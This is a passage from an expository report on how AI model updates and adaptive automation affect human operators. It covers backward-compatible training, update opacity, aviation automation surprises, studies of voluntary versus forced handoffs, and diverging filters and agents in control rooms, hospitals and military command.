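*L* = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

where *y* is 1 if the true answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and *p* is the probability that the new model gives to yes. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the true answer. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance, *D*:

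*D* = **1**(*h*₁(*x*) = *y*) · *L*.

The symbol **1**(…) equals 1 if the old model was right about the case and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises the total loss, *T*:

*T* = *L* + *λD*.

The developer chooses *λ*, the weight on new errors. Suppose the new model gives the true answer a probability of 0.6, so its loss is about 0.51 using natural logarithms. If *λ* is 2, the total loss triples to about 1.53 when the old model was right about the case, and stays at 0.51 when it was wrong. Training therefore puts more weight on the cases where people may have come to trust the old model.

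Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, but that pushes it to copy the old model's mistakes too. With logistic regression, increasing *λ* at first made the new model more compatible and reduced its performance only slightly. Beyond a certain point, each further gain in compatibility reduced performance more.

A developer with thousands of users can't fit a model to each person's habits, so the score covers every case the old model got right. An individual operator doesn't need all of those cases to stay right. If the operator always checks alarms from one section of the platform, for example, a new error there does little harm. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusted the penalty to individual users. The best version of this method improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7 percent on average, although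 the gains varied widely.

The score also counts every case equally, however serious the error. To calculate it, developers need to know the right answers. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which doctors have no universally accepted definition or test. The alarm filter has a similar problem, because nobody may ever find out which hidden alarms were important.

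### Update opacity

Developers retrain models partly because conditions drift away from the original training data. The philosopher Hatherley examines what users understand about such updates. Hatherley says update opacity occurs when experts who inspect a model cannot explain why its current version gives a different output from a previous version for the same input.

Suppose a doctor enters a patient's symptoms and history into a diagnostic system, which returns diagnosis *x*. The doctor accepts it. Some time later, after an update, a second patient arrives who is identical to the first in every relevant respect. The doctor enters the same information and the system returns diagnosis *y*. The newer version is not certain to be right in this case, even if it is better on average. The doctor has to decide which version to believe, and may also wonder whether the first patient received the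 wrong treatment. (Two hospitals with separately updated copies of the system could face the same disagreement on a single day.)

An explanation of how the current version reached *y* does not resolve this, because it leaves out what changed. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) also applies the idea to changes outside the model, such as a new alarm threshold, a different way of preparing the data or a redesigned screen. It adds that a full record of the change may not help a clinician who has no time to read it.

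Update opacity and incompatibility are different problems. The workers in the Marvin game never found out why Marvin made its errors, but they recovered once they had learned where the errors were. A doctor might understand why an update introduced new mistakes and still forget to check for them. An update that only corrects old errors can still be opaque, because the doctor can't tell a correction from a new mistake. Hatherley's argument that opacity slows relearning is plausible, but the Marvin experiment does not test it, since the workers could learn only from the results of their decisions.

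One objection is that human experts also change their advice without explaining why. Hatherley replies that people can ask an expert for the reasons, that an expert's judgement is less likely to change dramatically after a little new information, and that one model can affect millions of decisions. Being able to ask seems the most important difference for an operator. Some AI systems can now answer such questions too, but Hatherley warns that after-the-fact explanations may be rationalisations.

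### Occasional, regular and continuous updating

Hatherley distinguishes three updating regimes:

| | Conventional | Dynamic | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | Infrequent | Regular | Regular |
| Performance monitoring | Occasional | Constant | Constant |
| Collection of new training data | As needed | As needed | Constant |

Under the conventional regime, developers may learn of a problem only from a user's complaint or an occasional audit. The continuous regime feeds new data back into the model, so the model can continue to improve and keep up with change.

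The frequency of updates matters because relearning takes time. In the invented example with 100 cases, the team loses eight right answers per 100 while the operator keeps the old habits, then gains 2.5 per 100. If every update were equally disruptive and the operator relearned all at once, the gains from an update would outweigh the losses before the next one only if relearning took less than about 24 percent of the interval between them. With monthly updates, the operator would have about a week to relearn.

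Continuous updating may avoid such abrupt falls because each change can be very small, but small changes add up. Suppose each weekly update scores 0.99 for compatibility with the previous version, and no later update repairs the cases it breaks. After a year, the model would be right on only 59 percent of the cases it originally got right (0.99⁵² ≈ 0.59), even if its overall accuracy had risen. A developer who compared each version only with last week's would miss this cumulative loss. For the operator, the relevant comparison is with the version they learned to use, which may be many updates old.

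### Familiar users and newcomers

Hatherley holds that update opacity is most acute for users who already know a system and are confident in it. The invented example supports this in one respect, because the experienced operator does worse for a while than a newcomer who knows nothing about the model and accepts every answer. When the new model arrives, the newcomer goes from 80 right to 90, while the experienced operator drops from 95 to 87.

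This depends on how well the operator can do the task alone. An operator who solved cases with 95 percent accuracy instead of 75 would get 91 right immediately after the update, slightly more than the newcomer. Familiarity with the work therefore offers some protection against the risk that comes with familiarity with the model. In a control room the same people tend to have both, but the Marvin game excluded familiarity with the work by design.

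Experience also makes a person's beliefs slower to change. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a standard benchmark for how people should revise their estimate of an AI's accuracy:

new estimate = (*Sp* + *c*) ÷ (*S* + *c* + *f*).

Here *p* is the earlier estimate, *S* is the number of past cases it is worth, *c* is the number of new successes and *f* is the number of new failures. Suppose an operator has seen a filter handle 200 alarms of one type and estimates its accuracy on them at 95 percent. After an update, the filter handles only five of the next ten correctly. The operator's estimate should fall to 93 percent. A newcomer who started with the same estimate but weighted it as only ten cases should fall to 72.5 percent.

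The formula assumes that the filter's accuracy is constant. Under that assumption, it is reasonable for the experienced operator to adjust slowly, because 200 old observations should outweigh ten new ones. Someone who knew that engineers had replaced the model would give the old observations much less weight.

However, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people tended to rely heavily on a language model's advice from the start, and relied on it less only after seeing evidence of errors. A long good record may therefore do less to create trust than to preserve it when people later see errors.

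Hatherley's claim is most convincing if it means that experienced users lose the most compared with their own earlier performance. It is an open question whether they also make more errors than newcomers after an update. Bansal and colleagues could not answer it because all their workers had the same 75 rounds of practice before the change.

### Do people notice that a model has changed?

Even people who know about an update may misjudge its effect. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people trained a software agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. They corrected the agent's moves, and the system then offered a new version that matched their corrections. Most participants saw the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse.

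One group saw both versions on the grid they had just been correcting. When the new version was worse on average across 18 different grids, these participants correctly rejected it only 42.0 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Another group saw them on a grid where the two versions' scores differed most, and correctly rejected harmful updates 72.7 percent of the time.

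The low figure is understandable, because an update often fixes the problem that prompted it. But a platform operator who complains about one alarm and then checks that the new filter handles it correctly has learned very little about how the filter handles the other 4,999 alarms.

People also need to find out when the advice was wrong. Jones and colleagues had participants discuss reasoning questions with a language model that gave either consistently right or consistently wrong answers. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the helpful model 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without this feedback, participants followed the helpful model 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent, so they failed to tell the two apart. An operator with a filtered alarm list often lacks this feedback too.

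Feedback on an AI's answers does not always change users' stated expectations of it. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used AI help for three tasks. An earlier paper, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), reports that the AI was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel planning and 90 percent on questions about images. After each of 7,200 answers, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right in future. Their estimate did not change in 67.3 percent of cases.

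Across all the answers the researchers could compare with the benchmark, estimates moved about half as far as the benchmark required. Estimates that changed moved almost the full distance, and larger surprises were more likely to produce a change. Biswas and colleagues caution that someone whose estimate stayed the same may still have learned something, because people may round their estimates or ignore small shifts. The AI's accuracy on each task was also fixed throughout, so the study shows how people respond to feedback in general rather than to a model update.

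A closer parallel is a chess experiment in which the AI's advice was good 80 percent of the time for 20 moves, then only 20 percent for the last ten. Liu (2026) reanalysed the results in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. Participants' final choices were good 70 percent of the time just before the change, 21 percent in the next five moves and 33 percent in the last five. The moves they chose before seeing the advice did not get comparably worse, so the loss came from following the advice. Of 48 participants who had done reasonably well beforehand, only four got back to 90 percent of their earlier level. Ten moves is a short time to recover, but the change was also far larger than any a developer would knowingly release.

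With more practice, people can do much better. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), some participants worked with an overconfident AI. At first they judged 62 percent of its wrong answers to be correct. By the late trials this fell to 19 percent, while they still recognised 92 percent of its correct answers. However, the AI's overconfidence was consistent, so what they learned continued to apply.

Outside the laboratory, some users clearly notice updates. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) studied people in long-term relationships with AI companions. A third of the online discussions it analysed were about reactions to model changes or ways of coping with them, and the reactions were mostly negative. These users talk to the system constantly and read everything it writes. People who noticed no change would also have had little reason to post, so the study can't show how common it is to notice an update.

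### Recent work on reducing new errors

Researchers are still looking for ways to improve a model without introducing negative flips. In *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) distinguish this aim from work on keeping a model's parameters or its internal descriptions of data compatible between versions. Compatible descriptions can save an image search company from rebuilding its index, but they do not guarantee that a user will get the same correct answers as before.

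When an image classifier learns new categories, the boundaries between the old ones can blur. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) presents a training method that preserves those boundaries. On two standard image collections, the method consistently reduced negative flips while keeping or improving overall accuracy, so the trade-off that Bansal and colleagues found is not equally severe in every setting.

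Another approach is to identify risky answers after the update. Sheng and Lu tested five updates to open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025, along with one much larger jump in ability. In one negative flip, the old model correctly answered that the blue whale is the loudest animal on Earth, and the new model answered that it is the howler monkey. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's confidence best predicted negative flips. On harder mathematics and programming problems, measures of how far the two versions' probabilities diverged were more often useful, but no measure was best for every update.

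The old model's confidence did not reliably predict which answers would flip. Low confidence was a fairly good sign of a flip on one large set of multiple-choice questions, but little better than chance on a set of programming problems. An operator who had learned to double-check the old model's low-confidence answers would therefore have missed many of the new errors in programming.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of cases back to the old model. This repaired some negative flips but lost some of the new model's improvements. Only one of the three examples they discuss had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on a set of 164 programming problems. The operator would also face a third pattern of errors, which differs from that of either model and depends on which model answered.

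*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a more conservative change, which keeps a single answer model and adds a component that can only withhold answers. The component's threshold is set to limit how many correct answers it withholds. The change therefore cannot replace a right answer with a wrong one. A missing answer is also much easier for an operator to notice than a new mistake, but the operator then has to solve the case alone.

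## Unauthorised and unrecognised adaptation and the work it creates

A developer decides to release an update, but a system can also change without anyone deciding that it should. In the earlier example of a learning filter, a pressure alarm dropped off the platform's main list because the operator had ignored it three times in a quiet week. Nobody had approved its removal, and the operator may not have noticed that it was gone. A change is unauthorised if nobody entitled to approve it has done so, and unrecognised if the operator has not noticed it or has misread it. Solving one problem may not solve the other, since a manager can approve a change without telling the night shift, and an operator can notice a change that no manager has approved.

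### Approval and awareness

The aircraft and incidents that Billings describes include examples of all four combinations.

| | The crew knew | The crew did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | The MD-11 airliner rearranges its own subsystems after a failure and alerts the pilots | A wide-body aircraft landed in 1976 with its autopilot still in a steering mode |
| Not approved | A DC-10's automatic throttle had been unreliable for about a month before a 1984 landing | A Boeing 727's take-off warning had an intermittent fault in 1988 |

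The unapproved changes in the table are faults rather than designed adaptations, but they are useful comparisons because in both cases the equipment had stopped behaving as its makers and the airline intended.

Douglas designed the MD-11 to lighten the pilots' workload. When a component fails, the aircraft usually takes the corrective action itself and then shows an alert. The pilots can call up a diagram of the affected subsystem when they have time. Boeing's 757 and 767 instead alert pilots to failures that require action and leave the action to them.

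The 1976 crew, whose aircraft struck the runway with its tail, did not realise that an approved function, control wheel steering, was switched on. In this mode, the pilot still moves the control column, but the autopilot treats the movement as a command for how fast the aircraft should pitch or roll. With the autopilot off, the column acts on the controls directly. The pilot steers by hand in both cases, so steering probably gave the crew little clue to which mode was active.

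The DC-10 is in the "knew" column because its automatic throttle had already failed to reduce speed on the first leg of the same flight. The crew still relied on it to land in New York, although they didn't have to. The aircraft crossed the start of the runway 50 knots too fast and ended up in water beyond the far end. Knowing about a change does little to protect operators who keep working as before.

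The 727's crew tried to take off from Dallas–Fort Worth with the flaps and slats retracted, and the warning that should have stopped them apparently failed to sound. Fourteen people died. A crew cannot tell from silence alone that a warning is broken, because a working one is also silent when nothing is wrong.

Designers may also approve a kind of change that operators have not approved in the particular case. In 1972, an Eastern Air Lines jet was circling near Miami at 2,000 feet while its crew checked a suspected landing-gear fault. Investigators believed that light pressure on the control wheel released the autopilot's altitude hold. The autopilot was designed to allow this, but nobody in the cockpit had decided to stop holding altitude. The crew noticed the descent only seconds before the crash, which killed 99 of the 176 people on board.

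Engineers who approve the learning rule of an alarm filter have not approved each alarm that it will later hide. With a fixed rule, they could have inspected the list of hidden alarms before they approved the rule. An AI assistant that keeps notes between sessions can likewise change its behaviour after its developers have finished testing it. Anyone checking whether a result was approved therefore needs to distinguish approval of that result from approval of the process that produced it.

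### How an automation surprise develops

The effects of an unrecognised change are easiest to see in airliners. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew on simulator studies, surveys, incident reports and conversations with pilots and instructors. In their account, an automation surprise starts when a pilot makes a wrong input or the system changes mode by itself, and the crew's idea of what the automation will do no longer matches what it is set up to do. The surprise itself comes well after that, when the aircraft does something the crew did not expect.

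The risk is greatest when the automation acts without having just been instructed to, the operator's mental model of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. A filter that learns to hide alarms could easily meet all three conditions.

Watching for changes takes effort even when nothing changes. Woods and Sarter paraphrase one complaint as "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in." Training managers told them that the systems also needed more training time than airlines had, and that pilots learned a few basic modes in class and the rest while flying passengers.

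Operators often notice a change late. Flight crews generally discovered their misunderstanding from the aircraft's movements, not from the displays that showed what the automation was doing. For example, an aircraft might fly past the point where it should have started to descend. By then the crew could have little time to recover.

Automation that compensates well can delay the discovery further. In 1985, one engine of a China Airlines 747 lost power at 41,000 feet. The autopilot adapted to the failure as its designers intended and kept the wings under control, but this masked the symptoms that might have alerted the crew to the approaching loss of control. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled and dived, and he could not stabilise it until 9,500 feet.

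An operator who notices something odd must then diagnose it. A strange alarm list could mean a fault in the plant, a fault in the filter or a change in the filter's rules. Update opacity makes the last possibility hard to check. Even a fixed rule can take too long to work out. Billings describes an Indian Airlines A320 approaching Bangalore in 1990 in a mode that kept its engines at idle. The pilot flying said the flight director, which displays steering guidance, was off. The check captain pointed out that his own was still on, and one was enough to keep the mode active. According to the early data available to Billings, the recovery began at 140 feet, too low for the engines to regain power in time.

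An announced change can create diagnostic work as well. Before a DC-9 crashed in Boston in 1973, Delta had acquired it from another airline and replaced its flight director with one of a different make. The new device had a different display and switch, and turning the switch slightly too far selected a mode that gave no guidance to the runway. Twenty-five seconds before the aircraft hit a sea wall, a crew member said he didn't trust the device. Investigators could not establish that the crew had selected the wrong mode, but they thought the crew's preoccupation with questionable guidance had distracted them from their altitude.

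Replanning competes for the same attention. MITRE, a US research organisation, reproduces a pilot's report that data entry had taken priority over situation awareness on one flight. The aircraft missed a required altitude by 1,000 feet while the captain was busy programming the flight management computer.

Recovery is hardest when the automation is still acting on its old instructions. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) describes the 1994 crash of a China Airlines A300 at Nagoya, Japan, which killed 264 people. Conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot contributed to the accident.

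Most surprises end harmlessly, and Woods and Sarter credit this to pilots' skill at working around awkward automation. Their evidence shows how surprises unfold, but not how often they occur per flight. It also predates reforms such as the new US standards for flight guidance systems, which regulators completed in 2006 (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). Surprises still occurred after that. The aviation website Avi-Go describes a 2011 Thai Airways approach to Melbourne during which the autopilot unexpectedly changed the aircraft's pitch. After controllers told the crew to abandon the approach, the aircraft took about a minute to begin climbing.

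Designers sometimes told Woods and Sarter that a system involved in an incident had "performed as designed". Even if that was true and someone had approved the behaviour, the crew may not have known it was happening.

### A simple workload balance

Adaptation can save work on most tasks and still add work overall. Suppose that it saves *s* seconds per task, that watching for changes costs *m* seconds per task, and that a share *p* of tasks ends in a surprise costing *c* seconds. The average saving per task is

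*s* − *m* − *p* × *c*.

As an illustration with invented figures, let the adaptation save 4 seconds, the watching cost 1 second and a surprise cost 90 seconds.

| Surprise rate | Saved over 100 tasks | Spent watching | Lost to surprises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 s | 100 s | 180 s | 120 s saved |
| 5% | 400 s | 100 s | 450 s | 150 s lost |

The break-even rate is 3 ÷ 90, or about 3.3 percent. This is low enough to be a problem, because operators would find it hard to tell a rate of 2 percent from one of 5 percent. At 5 percent, 95 tasks in 100 still go well and each is 3 seconds quicker, so an operator could sincerely report that the system helps even though it wastes their time overall on every shift.

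Watching less to save time may make surprises more common. If an operator in the 2 percent case stopped watching and the rate of surprises rose to 4 percent, the average saving would fall from 1.2 seconds per task to 0.4.

The average also doesn't reflect when the work arrives. Woods and Sarter's escalation principle is that people have to monitor, communicate and think more as a situation becomes more unusual or urgent. Any work the automation adds tends to fall at the same moments. Ninety seconds of diagnosis is a nuisance in a quiet hour, but in the first two minutes of a shutdown it could mean missing the valve that failed to close. No number of 4-second savings on quiet days makes up for that, so the formula is useful for routine work but a poor guide to rare disasters.

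### Army pilots and voluntary handoffs

One way to prevent surprises is to ask the operator before changing anything. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested this with 24 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The pilots did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: switching off warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a drifting circle on target with a joystick and balancing the fuel in two tanks.

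An adaptive system could take over any of these jobs. It used a model to estimate workload from the combination of tasks under way. When the estimate rose too high, the system chose the job whose removal would help most, and when it fell too low, it chose one to give back. The automation was designed to score about 80 percent on most jobs, roughly the level of a good novice, so handing everything over was a poor strategy.

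Each pilot worked for ten minutes in each of four conditions, which combined voluntary or forced handoffs with a transparent or opaque display. In voluntary handoffs, the system suggested a change and the pilot decided whether to accept it, while in forced handoffs the system made the change and the pilot could not reverse it. The transparent display had a side panel showing the workload estimate and the thresholds for changing the automation, which the opaque display lacked.

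Vogl and colleagues concluded that transparent displays raised workload and that voluntary handoffs improved trust and awareness. They recommended opaque displays and voluntary handoffs by default, with explanations on request and forced changes only in emergencies. The table gives some of their average scores. Higher scores are better, except for the workload rating and the gaze measure.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
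|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Perceiving the current state | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Understanding the situation | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projecting what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
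| Gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18.0% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 13.6% |
| Stated trust in performance, out of 7 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The workload finding is doubtful. It comes from a statistical combination of ten measures, including ratings, heart activity, pupil size and task scores. When Vogl and colleagues tested the measures separately, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed significantly between the displays. Both averages are better with the transparent display, although the researchers describe them as worse. They had reversed the signs of these scores so that higher numbers meant more workload, and misreading the reversed scores may explain the contradiction. The pilots' own workload ratings barely differed between the displays.

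The case for voluntary handoffs is stronger. When pilots made the decision themselves, they understood the situation better with either display and did much better on the radio task. Part of the gain in understanding may come from remembering their own actions, since one test question was about which tasks had recently been automated, but that is still useful for someone supervising the automation to know. Pilots were slightly worse at reporting the current state of the display with voluntary handoffs, perhaps because the suggestions took some of their attention. How well they predicted what came next depended mainly on the display, and the averages were again better with the transparent one, contrary to the paper's text.

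The evidence for an effect on trust comes largely from where pilots looked. Vogl and colleagues took less time spent looking at an automated task as a sign of more trust, and only the result for the fuel task was significant by itself. The pilots' stated trust did not differ significantly. Looking less at automation that scores about 80 percent could also be complacency, so this result doesn't show that the pilots trusted the system the right amount.

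The "opaque" display withheld the reasons for a change but did not hide the change itself. It lacked the side panel but kept the automation switches visible in the corner of the screen. With voluntary handoffs, a switch turned red to suggest giving a job to the system and green to suggest taking it back, so the pilot saw every proposed change and approved or declined it. The switches also stayed in view during forced handoffs, and the pilots had practised with them beforehand. The study therefore does not support changing a system without telling its operator.

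### Students who had to ask for help

Voluntary handoffs did not significantly affect the combined workload measure in the Army study. *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, reports two NASA-funded experiments in which the burden was much greater when people had to request automation without a prompt. Students did a similar set of tasks, in which a computer could take over the joystick tracking, and the analysis included 36 students in each experiment.

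In the manual experiment, half the students could press the space bar whenever they wanted help. The computer then tracked the target for 10 seconds, after which the student took over again. Each of the other students received the same help at the same moments as a partner in the first group, but had no control over it. This method, called yoking, gives both groups the same amount of automation, so a difference between them should come from having to choose when to use it.

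Students who controlled the automation rated their workload at 73.5 out of 100, compared with 60.5 for their yoked partners, and managed the fuel tanks significantly worse. Bailey and colleagues concluded that deciding when to ask for help had become another task, because the students had to keep judging their own performance.

The burden was more likely wondering whether to press the key than pressing it. Most students had the automation on for only about 7 percent of the time, which comes to about 19 presses over three 15-minute trials, or one every two minutes or so. Students who asked for help more often also had poorer tracking and higher workload, though people who were struggling would naturally ask more often.

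In the other experiment, the computer estimated the student's engagement from electrical activity in the brain and switched the tracking accordingly. These students rated their workload at 58.6, which was not significantly lower than the 63.3 reported by yoked partners, who received the same switches regardless of their own brain activity. So there is no clear evidence that using brain signals to time the help lowered workload. But students with the brain-based system reported about 20 percent less workload than those who used the space bar, with no significant difference in performance. This may simply be because they did not have to choose when to switch.

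The Army and NASA results are compatible because approving a change takes less work than continually checking whether one is needed. The Army system monitored workload, proposed a specific change and let the pilot accept or decline it. The NASA students had to notice for themselves when they needed help, and the help ended after 10 seconds. But the studies also differed in their participants, tasks and automation, so a fair test would give the same people both prompted and unprompted control.

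### When asking for consent costs too much

Billings distinguishes management by consent, in which automation waits for the pilot's agreement, from management by exception, in which it acts unless the pilot intervenes. Consent keeps the pilot involved, at the price of a decision each time. The workload balance gives a rough idea of when that price is worth paying. If a request takes *a* seconds to read and answer, and lowers the surprise rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, asking saves time when

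*a* < (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *c*.

Suppose a request takes 2 seconds and prevents every surprise, with the other invented figures unchanged. At a surprise rate of 5 percent, asking turns a loss of 1.5 seconds per task into a saving of 1 second. At 2 percent, it reduces the saving from 1.2 seconds to 1. Asking is therefore faster than not asking when the surprise rate is above about 2.2 percent. It would save more time if operators no longer had to watch for changes between requests, but less if they habitually accepted every request unread, because they would still spend time answering but would prevent few surprises.

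A busy operator may need 5 seconds to answer instead of 2, which raises the break-even rate to 5.6 percent if a surprise still takes up 90 seconds. But surprises also take up more time when the operator is busy, so heavy workload alone is not a reason to stop asking. Urgency is a better reason, because a pilot has no time to weigh a proposal when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. For such cases, Billings wants pilots to understand and accept the automation's rules in advance, when they have time to think about them.

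The size of the change matters as much as its timing. During the shutdown on the platform, the filter hides 300 alarms, which would take the operator 15 minutes to read. If it asked permission to hide each one, the operator would have to read them all to answer sensibly, and the filter would save no time. A single request to apply the shutdown rule would take a few seconds. By contrast, the learning filter's removal of the pressure alarm after a quiet week could last for months, and the main list would show no trace of it. A request to approve that removal could wait for a calm moment, when the operator could reasonably spend even a full minute on the decision.

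## Several operators and several adapting systems

Ships, control rooms and hospitals depend on several people whose decisions affect one another, and some of these workplaces also use several adaptive systems. An operator who approves a change to a filter knows about it, but a colleague with a separate filter may not, so a change that helps one person can mislead another. An outcome may also result from many small adjustments that nobody ordered.

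### Two officers with different filters

Suppose two officers share a watch on a warship. One is responsible for aircraft and the other for vessels, and the ship's sensors are tracking 60 contacts. Each officer's screen has a filter that shows 15 of them. On the first day the filters are identical, so both officers see the same 15. Each filter then learns from its own officer's responses. The air officer mostly responds to fast aircraft and the surface officer to small boats, and after a few weeks only five contacts appear on both screens. (All the figures are invented.)

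| | Identical filters | Individual filters |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts on both screens | 15 | 5 |
| Contacts on one screen only | 0 | 20 |
| Contacts on neither screen | 45 | 35 |

Each officer now has a more useful screen, and between them they see 25 contacts instead of 15. But they have lost two thirds of the picture they used to share, and with it much of their common ground, the knowledge that people working together can assume they all have.

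The loss matters most when one of them says nothing. Suppose the surface officer thinks a certain contact has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. The air officer reports 90 percent of the dangerous contacts on the air screen and never reports a harmless one. If the contact is on both screens and the air officer stays silent, the chance of danger falls to about 1 percent:

0.1 × 0.1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.011.

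If the air officer's filter has hidden the contact, the silence is not evidence either way and the chance is still 10 percent. A surface officer who doesn't know what that filter hides will therefore underestimate the danger by a factor of nine.

The two filters can also learn a division of labour in which neither officer handles certain contacts. For example, a helicopter flying low and slowly over the water looks a little like a vessel to the air officer, who leaves it to the surface officer, while the surface officer leaves it to the air officer. Each filter learns that its officer ignores such contacts, and eventually neither filter shows them. If the officers had identical filters that kept the helicopter on the list, either of them might have asked who was responsible for it.

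Identical filters also have a weakness, because they make the same mistakes. If a common filter hides 10 percent of the important contacts, both officers miss those contacts. If two filters each hide 10 percent and their errors are unrelated, they hide only 1 percent from both officers. Individual filters could therefore make the team safer if the officers tell each other what they see. In the helicopter, however, the errors may be related, because each filter learns from an officer who is relying on the other officer.

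A designer could keep part of the shared picture by reserving ten of the 15 places for a common list and letting each filter choose the other five. The officers would then share at least ten contacts and see up to 20 between them. Marking the contacts that a colleague's filter has hidden would also help with the problem of silence, though it would give the officers more to read.

### Copies that diverge between sites

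Staff at two hospitals may also believe they are using the same system when their copies have learned to behave differently. A doctor who works at both can then get different diagnoses for identical patients, just as the doctor in the earlier example did before and after an update. Hatherley, drawing on earlier work with Sparrow (2023), calls this synchronic variation. It arises only if the hospitals update their copies separately, using different data or the same data in a different order.

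If two copies are each right on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they will disagree in the 18 percent of cases where exactly one of them is wrong (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A regulator who compared only the two hospitals' average accuracy would find no difference.

For the travelling doctor, each journey has the same effect as a model update, even if neither hospital's system has changed that day, because what the doctor has learned about the system's mistakes at one hospital may be wrong at the other. Warnings between colleagues become less reliable for the same reason. If doctors at the first hospital report that the system misses a certain condition in older patients, doctors at the second can't tell whether their copy does too.

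Adapting separately may help each copy fit its local patients better, which is a large part of the case for adaptation. In the example, the two copies are right almost 99 percent of the time when they agree, so a hospital could run a difficult case through both and investigate if they disagree. A doctor who sees only one answer can't tell when the copies disagree.

### Scenarios from military command and control

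The officers and hospitals each have a system that adapts as a unit, but military planners may soon have to work with systems whose many parts adapt to one another. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which is meant to use AI agents to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options. An AI agent pursues a goal without step-by-step instructions. It often uses software tools, draws on a memory of earlier work and delegates parts of the task to subagents.

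Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined how such agents could undermine established testing methods. They illustrated the problems with imagined scenarios, not real incidents, and inferred most of the problems from the agents' properties without empirical testing.

In one scenario, a planning system receives a campaign objective and develops options over a long planning cycle. Two staffs give it the same inputs but receive different plans, although neither has made a mistake. Each step depends on the one before, so a small early difference can grow. If two runs had a 95 percent chance of making the same choice at each step, they would have a 36 percent chance of matching throughout 20 steps (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The runs may also take different amounts of time, so one staff could still be waiting when the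 other is ready to act.

The system doesn't have to learn anything to give the two staffs different plans, but it also remembers earlier planning sessions, which could make the plans differ more. Different plans are helpful if the staffs compare them before choosing, like a second medical opinion, but dangerous if each staff assumes that the other has the same plan. Neither staff can judge this risk from its own plan, however good that plan is, so Richard and colleagues want testers to measure how widely the plans vary.

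The same planning system uses three subagents, which separately plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each produces a valid plan, but the plans assume different timelines and force positions. For example, the supply plan might have a group of ships refuelling in port on Tuesday, while the strike plan has them at sea that day. Testing either subagent alone would not reveal the conflict, because it appears only when someone combines the plans.

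Human staffs also make conflicting plans, but they have to talk to one another to coordinate them, and a supply officer might notice the conflict in conversation. In the scenario, the main agent does the coordinating, so that chance to notice the conflict is lost. Agents may also pass their work to one another as written summaries, which can easily omit an assumption about dates. The amount of checking grows quickly as a designer adds subagents, because three plans make three pairs to compare and ten make 45. Some conflicts also arise only among three or more plans.

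In another scenario, a system coordinates several levels of command and reorders their priorities as the campaign changes. It might move a unit up the list because new intelligence has arrived, or because it has wrongly inferred what the commander wants. The commander sees the same change in both cases. Since a healthy system and a faulty one are about equally likely to produce this output, it barely changes the odds of a fault under the earlier formula. Lower levels of command then reassign their own forces to match the new priorities, which makes a mistake harder to trace and reverse.

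The commander could ask which report prompted the change. A system that had no new report to cite would look suspicious. But a genuine report doesn't show that the change was right, because the system could still have misjudged what the report implied for the commander's aims.

Giving everyone the same picture would not solve these problems by itself. Richard and colleagues also imagine a system that maintains a single picture of the sea for a group of ships and passes it from one watch to the next. An officer coming on duty inherits the system's inferences along with its observations, and can't tell them apart. The ships share more awareness than they would with separate filters, but if the system wrongly infers that a contact is a fishing boat, every ship has the same wrong label. The label may also look more credible after several watches have accepted it.

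### When central direction is slow or cut off

These difficulties might lead a designer to prefer central control. The main argument for self-organisation is that local parts can keep adjusting when the centre is slow, overloaded or out of contact. If the oil platform lost its central alarm computer, small filters in each section could still respond to their own alarms and to neighbouring filters.

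A robot swarm consists of many simple robots that follow local rules, such as staying near their neighbours and moving in roughly the same direction. No robot is indispensable, and the group doesn't need a leader that could fail. *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) points out that this decentralisation also makes a swarm difficult for people to control. An operator introduces a central element, which can override the local behaviour that made the swarm robust.

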